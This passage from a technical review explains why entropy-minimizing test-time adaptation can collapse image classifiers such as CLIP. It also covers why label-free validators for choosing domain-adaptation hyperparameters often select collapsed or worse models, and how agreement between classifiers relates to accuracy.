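*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) identifies an earlier cause of the bias in vision-language models such as CLIP. These models convert an image and each class name into lists of numbers, treat each list as a direction in space, and choose the class whose direction is closest to the image's. Corruption makes the images' directions more alike. On CIFAR-10-C, a ten-class benchmark of corrupted images, noise raised the average similarity between images from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. If the directions become similar enough, the same class name is closest to all of them.

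Kang and Guo prove that if a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. This holds because entropy is an average of −ln p over the classes, so it can't be smaller than −ln p for the most probable one. The class's average probability is therefore at least 37% when the average entropy is 1, and at least 90% when it is 0.1. As training drives the entropy to zero, this probability must approach 100%.

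The proof covers the end of the process better than its beginning. Before adaptation, CLIP was still 45% accurate on noisy images, whereas a model that ranked one class first for every image would be about 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. Tent's effect on CLIP depended heavily on the type of corruption. In Kang and Guo's tests, it raised accuracy from 76% to 85% on weather effects such as snow and fog, but lowered it from 45% to 24% on noise. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose by less than a percentage point.

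Six of the seven vision-language models tested showed the same kind of collapse. On the corruptions where a model collapsed, it assigned an average of 61% to 96% of the images to one class, depending on the model. *CLIPTTA* (2025) adds that the entropy gradient keeps reinforcing the dominant class as the imbalance grows, which speeds up the collapse.

### Why entropy minimization helps at first

The original explanation for Tent's success was that confident predictions are more often correct, so strengthening them should help. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma*. They split a set of ImageNet photographs with moderate noise into one part for adaptation and one for evaluation. Then they removed from the adaptation part every image the classifier had initially classified correctly, 45% of the total, and ran Tent on the rest.

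Accuracy on the evaluation images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points when no images were removed. Also removing every image whose true class was among the classifier's ten most probable answers still left a gain of 7.9 points. Tent therefore improved the classifier using only images that it had initially misclassified.

This result depends on the conditions. Chen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with severe corruptions, five different classifiers and one image at a time. Average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 33.2% when Tent adapted to all images, and 21.7% when it adapted only to misclassified ones. Adapting only to misclassified images lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of classifier and corruption type, but raised it in some of the others. On blurred images, for example, one classifier's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 42.9%.

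Press and colleagues explain the gains by clustering. They followed a ResNet-50 through up to 50,000 steps of Tent on three collections of corrupted images, and measured two things:

- **Silhouette score.** This is high when each image's features lie close to the rest of their own cluster and far from the next one.
- **Shift distance.** This is the average distance between the centres of the clusters and the average features of the matching classes in the clean source data.

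Each run had two phases, before and after accuracy peaked. The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so entropy minimization tightened the clusters throughout. In the first phase, the clusters stayed near the source classes, and accuracy rose as they tightened (the correlation between the two changes was 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters drifted away from the source classes, and accuracy fell more the further they drifted (correlation −0.79).

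This explains how training on a model's own predictions can improve accuracy even when some of them are wrong. If most images of a class lie in one loose cluster, tightening it pulls in the outlying images, and some of them cross the decision boundary to the correct side. But the boundaries were fitted to the source clusters, so they become unreliable once the target clusters have moved far away. Entropy keeps falling in the second phase, so it can't be used to detect this. The distance between the source and target clusters could be, but measuring it requires the source data, which Tent's users often don't have.

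### Using the process to estimate accuracy

Press and colleagues used these dynamics to estimate a classifier's accuracy. A classifier is usually accurate if its target clusters are already tight. Entropy minimization changes few of its answers in that case, but many if the clusters are loose.

The method records the classifier's answers to 1,000 images, runs 1,000 steps of a form of entropy minimization, and checks which answers have changed. Each changed answer counts for more if the classifier was initially confident in it. The total x then gives the estimated accuracy in percent through a curve fitted on data with labels:

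accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

A total of 0 gives 75.7%, and a total of 100 gives 47.3%.

Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the next best method and 11.81 for Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold. The threshold was more accurate on several datasets, including ImageNet-V2, and the new method's largest error was 21.6 points, on photographs that researchers had picked because classifiers get them wrong. The estimate describes the classifier before adaptation and depends on how many answers change during training, not on how low the entropy gets, so it can still be useful when the adapted model has collapsed.

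### A toy model that improves and then fails

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) show in *RDumb* that entropy minimization can help and then fail even with two classes and two input features. They drew each class from its own bell-shaped cloud of points, with the two clouds side by side, and trained a normalization layer followed by a linear classifier to tell the classes apart. To imitate a distribution shift, they rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at a right angle to the line between the classes. They then ran Tent for 60,000 steps, changing only the two scales in the normalization layer.

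Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it peaked and then collapsed. The classifier is confident about points far from its boundary, and strong noise spreads the points widely, so Tent could lower the entropy by giving the noisy direction more weight. As it did so, the scales passed through values that gave high accuracy, but the objective did not favor those values, so training continued past them.

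This toy model fails even though neither class dominates its predictions. Its classifier has no bias term and the data are centred, so about half the points lie on each side of the boundary throughout. Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any fall below the unadapted model's accuracy, which is broader than giving nearly every input the same answer. Adaptation can therefore fail without prediction bias, so a balanced mix of predictions doesn't prove that it is going well.

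The toy model also predicts that the scales keep growing. Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. This timing makes it a poor warning sign and suggests that it accompanies the collapse more than it causes it. *The Entropy Enigma* argues that growing logits aren't the usual problem in test-time adaptation, because the final layer stays fixed. However, larger scales in earlier layers can still increase the logits by enlarging that layer's inputs, and Chen and colleagues measured such growth under Tent.

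*RDumb* built streams of 7.5 million images, in which one corruption gradually changes into the next, to study how the failure develops over long periods. The table shows average accuracy over each stream.

| Stream | Unadapted | Means and standard deviations only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.1% | 42.6% | 3.9% |
| Medium | 17.3% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Hard | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Tent starts by recomputing the same means and standard deviations, so the entropy gradient accounts for the whole difference between the last two columns. Short tests can miss this effect, since a related method that also minimizes entropy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Most of the other methods in the comparison, including several with built-in protection against collapse, also ended up worse than the unadapted model on at least some streams. Simply resetting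 the model at regular intervals worked well.

Collapse can also be sudden and permanent. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Han, Na and Hwang (2025) tested several methods on fifteen corruptions in a row. One method, pseudo-labelling, trains a model on its own top answers as if they were true labels. Its error rose from 46% on the ninth corruption to 94% on the tenth, and was above 98% on the remaining five. One of those five was a mild change in brightness, on which the unadapted model had an error of only 26%. The entropy formula suggests why a model can get stuck. When p is close to 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a model that is certain of one class receives almost no gradient to change its prediction.

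In the same study, Tent lowered the average error from 55.8% to 51.0%. Han and colleagues attribute its stability to a low learning rate, which also limits how much it can adapt.

### Which models fail

The starting model evidently affects the outcome as much as the severity of the corruption does. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on CIFAR-10-C. Tent brought the largest average benefit, and it helped most on the noisiest images, the kind on which Kang and Guo saw CLIP collapse. Over a long stream, however, Tent's accuracy did not improve steadily, while the other two methods' accuracy did. In the *RDumb* experiments, a conventional classifier didn't collapse under Tent on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images.

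Chance also matters. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used DeYO, an entropy-based method, to adapt one classifier five times to the same kind of blurred photographs, one image at a time, changing only the random seed between runs.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
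| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

All five runs were more accurate than the unadapted classifier, which scored about 27%. But their accuracies differed by up to 12 points while their entropies were nearly the same, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. Shamsi and colleagues call this underspecification: many sets of parameters reach the same low entropy, and the objective doesn't favour the accurate ones. In the extreme case, a two-class classifier could reverse every answer without changing its entropy.

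## What hyperparameter searches select when no target labels are available

Developers who adapt a classifier to a new domain without target labels must choose its hyperparameters and checkpoint by a label-free score. The model they choose is usually a few percentage points less accurate than the best candidate if they use one of the better scores, but with a worse score they can end up with a collapsed model, or with one almost as bad even when they search only eight settings. The worst failures occur when the candidates include collapsed models or when developers select on the same quantity that the training optimized.

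Much of the evidence comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the usual loss for this training as

L = L_cls + λ L_adapt.

L_cls is the classification loss on source images, and L_adapt is an adaptation loss, such as a measure of how much the network's features differ between source and target images. Developers set λ, the weight on the adaptation loss. If λ is too low, the model hardly adapts, and if it is too high, the adaptation loss can undo what the model learned from the source labels. A validator is a score for choosing such settings and checkpoints. In experiments where researchers have the target labels, they can also use oracle selection, which picks the model with the best true target accuracy.

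Most published accuracies come from oracle selection, which uses target labels to choose models. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with official code, 33 had code that selected models this way. Six papers claimed to use certain label-free validators, but the code for five of them used target labels instead. Developers who follow such a paper without target labels should therefore expect lower accuracy than it reports.

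### What validators measure

The simplest validator is the average entropy of a model's predictions on target images, where lower is better. Soft neighborhood density (SND) instead compares the network's features for every pair of target images, converts each image's similarities to the others into probabilities, and averages the entropy of those probabilities. A high value means that most images have many close neighbours, which suggests tight clusters, but the value is highest when all the images lie in a single cluster.

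Batch nuclear norm (BNM) is the sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per image and one column per class. The singular values measure how far the rows spread in independent directions, so the score is high when predictions are confident and cover many classes. Information maximization, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, is high under the same two conditions.

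ClassAMI is one of the validators that Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) introduced in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. A clustering algorithm sorts the features into groups, and the score measures how well these groups match the predicted classes. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

Suppose 1,000 target images fall evenly into ten classes. The table below gives the scores of three idealized models, all of which assign probability 1 to one class for every image. The perfect model's features form ten tight clusters, one for each class. The collapsed model has nearly identical features for all images and gives them all the same label. The third model has the same ten clusters as the perfect model but gives each one the wrong label.

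| Validator | Better when | Perfect model (100% accurate) | Collapsed model (10%) | Wrong class names (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SND | high | 4.60 | 6.91 | 4.60 |
| BNM | high | 100 | 31.6 | 100 |
| Information maximization | high | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| ClassAMI | high | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the collapsed model from the perfect one, and SND ranks the collapsed model higher. The other three validators detect the collapse, but none of the five can detect wrong class names. A milder version of the class-name error occurs in practice. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training a network to make the two domains look alike can pull target images into the wrong source class. Accuracy then falls even though the domains appear better aligned.

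BNM and information maximization also favour balanced predictions even when the true classes are unbalanced. If 900 of 1,000 photographs show deer and 100 show foxes, a perfect classifier has a nuclear norm of √900 + √100 = 40. A classifier that labels half the photographs "fox" scores 44.7 but is at most 60% accurate.

Two other validators use source labels. Source accuracy is the share of held-out source images that the model classifies correctly. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other, deep embedded validation (DEV). DEV reweights the errors on those images with the method for covariate shift described earlier, but compares features instead of the images themselves. It trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features, and gives more weight to source images that resemble target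 images. The result is unbiased only if the source features also cover the target features. DEV includes a correction to reduce noise, but this correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become extreme when the weights barely differ.

### Selecting from all algorithms at once

In the 2021 study by Musgrave and colleagues, the pool of candidate models included collapsed ones. They trained many models with a range of adaptation algorithms on eleven tasks and selected the model with the best score for each task. One task used handwritten digits, six came from Office-31, which has 31 classes of objects, and four came from Office-Home, which has 65. The ten Office tasks each required adapting from one kind of picture to another, such as from product photographs to webcam images.

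Models selected by SND had an accuracy of 10.0% on the digits, 3.2% on every Office-31 task and 1.5% on every Office-Home task. These are one in 10, one in 31 and one in 65, the accuracy of a model that gives every image the same label. Models selected by DEV had the same accuracy on ten of the eleven tasks and 0.6% on the other.

Musgrave and colleagues then filtered out every model whose source accuracy was less than 98% of the unadapted model's, reasoning that a model that fails on source images is unlikely to work on target images. The table shows averages over the eleven tasks.

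| Validator | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximization | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| SND with the ranking reversed | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

The filter fixed the worst failures of DEV but did not help SND. The models selected using SND had evidently kept nearly all of their source accuracy while giving every target image the same label, so good source accuracy does not rule out this kind of collapse. Choosing the model with the lowest SND worked far better than choosing the one with the highest.

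Even the best of these results is below the average for the unadapted models, which was about 71.5% on the same tasks. That average comes from a separate part of the target data, but adaptation followed by label-free selection probably did more harm than good on average. Collapsed models were only part of the cause. When Musgrave and colleagues used the labels to remove every model less accurate than the unadapted one, the correlation between validator scores and accuracy among the rest was still below 0.3 on average.

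Selection also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On most tasks, using a validator lost much more accuracy than the best algorithm gained over DANN, an older method that trains image features to be indistinguishable across domains. The validators did better when the algorithm was fixed in advance and the search covered only its settings and checkpoints. For one algorithm, selecting by information maximization then lost only 1.2 points on average, though for many combinations of algorithm and validator the loss varied widely from task to task.

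### Ranking a million checkpoints

The 2022 benchmark by Musgrave and colleagues focused on these more favourable searches within one algorithm. They trained each of ten adaptation algorithms on 31 tasks, with 100 random settings per task. With 20 checkpoints per run, and two versions of the features on 19 of the tasks, this produced a million checkpoints. They then compared 35 variants of eight validators.

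They measured success with a weighted rank correlation, because an ordinary one can hide the errors that matter most for selection. They ranked each checkpoint by validator score and by accuracy, then divided each rank by the highest rank. The checkpoint's weight is the square of the larger fraction, so a checkpoint at the top of either ranking gets a weight of 1, and one in the middle of both gets 0.25.

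The ordinary and weighted correlations can differ greatly. For models adapted from photographs to artworks, the ordinary correlation between low entropy and accuracy was 84.5, where 100 means identical rankings, but the weighted correlation was only 24.7. Checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same entropy, so the lowest entropy was a poor guide to which of them was most accurate. For a validator based on how tightly the features cluster, the ordinary correlation on one task was 58.5 and the weighted correlation was 0.0, because the least accurate checkpoints had the highest scores.

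For each algorithm, Musgrave and colleagues used the validator with the best average weighted correlation to choose the top five training runs. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with oracle selection. The loss was at most 2.7 points for the four algorithms where the best validator was ClassAMI or BNM, and 3.3 to 6.3 points for the six where it was source accuracy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because finding the best validator for each algorithm required target labels.

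The averages also don't show that the selected models were sometimes worse than the unadapted one. On the 19 tasks from the digit, Office-31 and Office-Home datasets, this happened in 66 of the 190 combinations of algorithm and task, but never with oracle selection. The table gives some examples, along with two cases in which selection did no harm.

| Task | Algorithm | Validator | Unadapted | Selected | Oracle |
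|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | BNM | ClassAMI | 57.6% | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| Webcam images to product photographs | BSP | source accuracy | 71.5% | 43.8% | 71.5% |
| Webcam images to product photographs | GVB | source accuracy | 71.5% | 54.9% | 74.6% |
| Photographs to sketches | GVB | source accuracy | 47.9% | 47.9% | 59.8% |
| Artworks to clip art | MCC | ClassAMI | 41.2% | 52.3% | 55.1% |

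The fourth row, from the DomainNet126 dataset, shows a different kind of failure. Training on source images alone often gives the best source accuracy, so this validator ranked the unadapted model first. For six algorithms, the models it selected therefore had almost exactly the unadapted model's accuracy on all twelve tasks. Developers using this validator would lose the benefit of adaptation, but they wouldn't deploy a model worse than the one they started with.

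### Eight settings can be enough

A search can fail badly even when it has few settings to choose from. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) studied methods that update a model on unlabelled images as they arrive in use. For most methods, they tried eight settings, combining four learning rates with two values of momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next). For EATA and SAR, two methods related to Tent, they tried eight more. They ran the whole adaptation with each setting, added up the validator's scores along the way, and selected the setting with the best total.

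On CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted model was 53.6% accurate. Tent reached 60.2% with the best of its eight settings, but only 5.3% with the setting that had the lowest entropy. The median setting reached 54.5%, so selecting by entropy was much worse than choosing at random would usually be. This is probably because the settings that lowered entropy the most also caused the kind of collapse described earlier for Tent.

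However, entropy worked well as a validator on ImageNet-C for AdaContrast, which trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features and predictions. The AdaContrast setting with the lowest entropy was also the most accurate, at 33.3%. A consistency validator, which measures how little predictions change when an image is recoloured, blurred or cropped, selected a setting with 3.9% accuracy. For Tent on the same images, entropy selected a setting with 1.5% accuracy, while consistency selected one with 29.8%, close to the best possible 31.4%.

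The next table shows average accuracy over five datasets. The unadapted models averaged 44.2%. The "100 labels" column shows the accuracy of the setting that scored highest on 100 random labelled target images.

| Method | Trains on | Entropy | Consistency | SND | 100 labels | Median setting | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | entropy | 16.4% | 47.1% | 42.8% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 48.3% |
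| EATA | entropy | 13.5% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 49.5% | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| SAR | entropy | 26.0% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| AdaContrast | similarity of altered copies | 48.8% | 20.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| RMT | similarity of altered copies | 45.8% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 45.8% | 48.9% |
| MEMO | entropy over altered copies, with a reset after each image | 47.3% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 48.9% |

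The choice of validator can also change which method looks best. With oracle selection, EATA ranks second and Tent sixth among the seven methods tested, but Tent beats EATA under four of the five validators that use no target labels.

### Selecting on the training signal

Cygert and colleagues propose selecting hyperparameters using a signal that the method did not train on. They recommend the consistency validator for Tent, EATA and SAR, and SND for AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO. Selecting this way usually came within a few points of oracle selection, while selecting on the training signal performed poorly.

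One explanation is that training improves its own objective whether or not accuracy improves. Among the finished models, the objective's value then mainly reflects how strongly each hyperparameter setting optimized it. A signal that training did not directly optimize still provides independent information about accuracy, at least until training starts to affect that signal indirectly.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in domain adaptation when they varied the weight of the adaptation loss over nine values, from 0.1 to 10, for two algorithms. CDAN trains features to hide which domain an input came from, while MCC trains a model to confuse classes less often in its target predictions, an objective much closer to entropy. Compared with oracle selection, selecting by entropy lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for CDAN and 26.2 points for MCC. Selecting by source accuracy lowered it more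 for CDAN (10.7 points) than for MCC (5.2 points).

In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained models to maximize the information maximization score and then used the same score as a validator. The score favoured a high weight on the adaptation loss, but accuracy fell sharply as the weight rose. Plots showed that accuracy fell because the features of the target images had moved away from those of the source images, which still formed clear clusters. This movement barely affected the score because the score depended only on the predictions of a classifier trained on the same objective.

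They kept information maximization as the score but calculated it with a classifier that was not trained during adaptation. They trained this new two-layer classifier on the adapted features with source labels, then computed the score from its target predictions. Combined with source accuracy, this score tracked target accuracy well even when the original score was the training objective.

The 2022 benchmark by Musgrave and colleagues is also consistent with this pattern. BNM is both a validator and an adaptation algorithm. ClassAMI was the best validator for the BNM algorithm, while BNM was the best validator for ATDOC, an algorithm that trains a model on its own predicted labels.

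The rule has exceptions. MEMO minimizes entropy, yet it lost only 1.6 points on average when its settings were selected by entropy. It resets the model after each image, so errors can't accumulate, but it took about 47 times as long as Tent on CIFAR-100-C. RMT trains on the similarity of altered copies, yet the consistency validator matched oracle selection for it on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On ImageNet-C, RMT lost 7.8 points with the same validator. The recommended combination can also fail. SAR trains on entropy, but with its setting chosen by consistency it was 48.8% accurate on CIFAR-100-C, below the unadapted model's 53.6%.

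Cygert and colleagues also derived the rule from the same experiments they used to show that it works, so a new dataset would be a stronger test. Their results under harder conditions were less encouraging.

### The quality of the pool

The same validator, method and list of settings can give opposite results depending on how many candidates have collapsed. Cygert and colleagues showed this by varying the batch size, the number of images the model processes at once. The table gives Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C.

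| Batch size | Setting with the lowest entropy | Median setting | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3% | 54.5% | 60.2% |
| 32 | 25.9% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| 64 | 57.9% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| 128 | 66.1% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

With batches of 128, the Tent setting with the lowest entropy did slightly better than the median setting. Larger batches give Tent steadier estimates of the target data and also fewer updates, since it makes one per batch. Either effect could prevent collapse, which would leave no collapsed models to select. But at the same batch size, the EATA setting with the lowest entropy averaged 44.5%, against 66.4% for the median setting.

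Longer adaptation had the opposite effect. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream of images ten times with the same settings, the median accuracy of the Tent candidates on CIFAR-100-C fell from 54.5% to 13.9%. Many more candidates had failed, although the best one still reached 60.4%.

Validators that had worked on the shorter stream became unreliable on the longer one. Choosing Tent's settings with labels from another benchmark, ImageNet-C, gave 59.6% accuracy on the shorter stream, almost the best possible, but only 28.7% on the longer one. For AdaContrast on ImageNet-R, accuracy with the settings chosen by SND fell from 39.2% on the shorter stream to 7.4% on the longer one, where the oracle choice reached 36.8%. A developer who checks a validator on a short trial could therefore choose settings that fail once the model has been in use for longer.

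Selecting by source accuracy worked better here. For Tent on the longer CIFAR-100-C stream, it gave the same 60.4% as oracle selection. Cygert and colleagues found that, of their validators without target labels, only source accuracy clearly separated workable settings from degenerate ones, although it usually missed the best setting. Models that collapse under test-time adaptation often seem to lose their source accuracy too. In domain adaptation, however, the 2021 SND results show that a model can keep its source accuracy while its target predictions collapse, because it continues to train on source labels.

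Whether a proxy tracks accuracy can depend on the range of the search. Chen and colleagues found that SND tracked accuracy when the weight of MCC's adaptation loss ranged from 0.1 to 1, but favored less accurate models when they extended the range to 10.

### Does a larger search do more harm?

These experiments support only part of the idea that heavy search makes a proxy fail. Neither Musgrave and colleagues nor Cygert and colleagues varied the number of candidates while holding everything else fixed, and comparing their results doesn't settle the question. In Musgrave and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, selecting among thousands of checkpoints per task within a single algorithm lost only 1.7 to 6.3 points with the best validators, while in Cygert and colleagues' experiments, using entropy to select among eight settings lost 55 points.

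For a fixed mix of candidates, the effect of search size follows from the earlier selection argument. Suppose one of Tent's eight settings leads to collapse and has the lowest entropy. A developer who selects the setting with the lowest entropy has a 12.5% chance of ending up with it after trying one setting at random, 50% after trying four, and 100% after trying all eight. A larger search does more harm in this case, but the harm peaks at just eight candidates because collapse is so common in the pool.

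A larger search can also help if the validator rejects the bad candidates. Chen and colleagues extended their held-out score into the Augmentation Consistency Metric (ACM), which combines source accuracy, the variety of labels that the new classifier predicts on target images, and the share of those images whose predicted label stays the same when the image is altered. For each of four adaptation algorithms, they used a search algorithm that tried up to 50 settings and used earlier scores to decide what to try next. This optimizes the score more strongly than 50 random trials would.

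They compared the results with a software library's manually tuned default settings on VisDA-2017, where models trained on computer-generated images must classify real ones.

| Algorithm | Default settings | Settings with the best ACM |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| CDAN | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| MDD | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| MCC | 75.3% | 78.4% |

All four algorithms improved, by 2.8 to 4.8 points, which shows that a search of dozens of trials guided by a label-free score can find better settings than manual tuning. The comparison uses only the final result of each search, so it can't show whether accuracy peaked before the fiftieth trial.

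Chen and colleagues also tested older validators on a smaller grid for the same dataset, with twelve MCC settings and ten checkpoints per setting. Selecting by entropy gave accuracy 66.3 points below oracle selection, and selecting by SND gave accuracy 67.7 points below. The gap was 1.7 points for ACM and 0.7 for the simpler held-out score. They all selected from the same pool, so the difference came entirely from the validators.

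### What a hundred labels add

A few target labels can prevent most of these failures. In experiments by Cygert and colleagues, choosing settings on 100 random labelled images came within one point of oracle selection in 20 of the 30 combinations of method and dataset. The largest loss was 3.7 points.

100 labels can work this well, despite the standard error of nearly five points calculated earlier, because all the candidates were tested on the same images. If two models agree on most of them, much of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison. Models with nearly equal accuracy are still hard to rank, but choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly, and a model with 5% accuracy is easy to reject.

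Settings tuned with labels on another benchmark did at least as well as settings chosen with target labels in 17 of the 30 combinations, but the settings from another benchmark had much larger failures. With them, EATA lost 21 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 3.7 points when 100 target labels guided the choice.

Musgrave et al. (2021) and You et al. object to this use of labels. They argue that any labelled target images should go into training, which would turn the task into semi-supervised adaptation. The results above are a reason to keep some for selection, since even a small set can be enough to show that a model is worse than one with no adaptation. Training on a hundred labels might improve the model only slightly, and the developers would have no way to tell whether the training had worked.

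### Recent validators and comparisons

Newer validators often combine several scores so that one can compensate for the weakness of another. The Transfer Score, from Yang, Qian and colleagues' *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023), rewards a classifier whose boundaries divide the feature space evenly, features that form clusters, and a high information maximization score. Yang and colleagues added the last part because the clustering measure can stay high when all the images lie in a single cluster. They report a correlation of 0.97 with target accuracy in a preliminary experiment. But some adaptation methods train directly on information maximization, and Chen and colleagues saw it fail as a validator under those conditions.

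Selection remains a problem in medical work. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found that in most scenarios the pool contained a capable adapted model, but the validators did not reliably identify it. When the choice included different algorithms, most validators correlated only weakly with target accuracy, and many tended to rank worse checkpoints higher. Many also selected a model that was worse than one trained only on source data. This happened, for example, when MCC models were selected by information maximization, a score that closely resembles MCC's training signal.

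Comparing the candidates with one another is a more promising approach. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that do this. EnsV averages the predictions of all candidates, treats the most likely class for each image as its label, and selects the model that matches these labels most often. CODA also estimates which classes each model tends to confuse, and calculates how likely each model is to be the best. Kay and colleagues designed CODA to choose which images people should label, but its starting estimate needs no labels.

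The table shows how many points less accurate the selected model was than the best one in the pool. Kay and colleagues did not report DEV or entropy for the last three datasets.

| Target data | Source accuracy | DEV | Entropy | EnsV | CODA without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet126, average of 12 tasks | 2.4 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| DomainNet126, worst task | 4.7 | 49.3 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
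| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.8 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 9.8 | – | – | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 4.3 | – | – | 13.1 | 11.3 |

Entropy did fairly well on DomainNet126, perhaps because the pool of models lacked the extreme settings that a hyperparameter search would include. It contained 20 checkpoints from each of ten algorithms and did not come from such a search.

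EnsV and CODA have an advantage when only a few candidates have collapsed. A model that calls every animal a deer disagrees with the majority on most images, so it gets a low score however confident it is. This protection depends on the other candidates being mostly right, because a model that avoids a mistake they share scores lower than the rest. That may have happened on Camelyon17, where both methods did much worse than source accuracy and the pool had only 40 checkpoints from four training methods. Camelyon17 is also the dataset where ODP-Bench found that models with higher agreement scores tended to be less accurate.

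## Agreement between classifiers as a measure and as a target

High agreement between two classifiers is evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Under many distribution shifts, agreement gives good estimates of accuracy once the usual gap between the two has been measured on labelled source data. Training classifiers to agree can make them more accurate, but it also makes their mistakes more alike, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence of accuracy.

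### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose two classifiers sort 100 photographs into deer and foxes, and each gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 photographs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. Because there are only two classes, the classifiers give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 64 + 4 = 68 photographs.

For two equally accurate classifiers with independent errors, a developer can work backwards from agreement:

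accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2.

If two classifiers agree on 68% of examples, the formula gives an accuracy of 80%. It has to assume that both classifiers are right more often than wrong, because two classifiers with 20% accuracy would also agree on 68%.

The next table keeps both classifiers at 80% accuracy and changes only how many of their 20 mistakes fall on the same photographs.

| Shared mistakes | True accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy according to the formula |
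|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 4 (independent errors) | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, derive the exact relation for two classes. If e₁ is the error rate of the model under evaluation and e₂ that of the second model, then

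accuracy − agreement = e₂(1 − 2e₁) − 2C.

C is the covariance of the errors, which is the share of inputs that both models get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. With ten shared mistakes, C is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 and the right-hand side is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, so agreement happens to equal accuracy. With more shared mistakes, agreement exceeds accuracy.

In the extreme case, two classifiers label every animal a deer. They always agree, but their accuracy is just the share of photographs that show deer.

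*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) proves that two binary classifiers with error rates a and b, both below one half, can disagree on any share of inputs from |a − b| to a + b. Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement. If two classifiers disagree on 40% of inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so one must have an error rate of 20% or more. Complete agreement, however, doesn't rule out a high error rate.

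Several methods extend the idea to larger groups of classifiers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, estimate all the accuracies from how the classifiers' predictions vary together, and prove that the estimates approach the true values if the errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) offers a partial check on that assumption. A developer with four classifiers makes a separate estimate from each group of three, and inconsistent estimates suggest that the errors are correlated. The check is only partial because four copies of one classifier also give consistent estimates, although they share every error. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories.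 If a set of predictions breaks a rule, at least one classifier must be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from a fitted line

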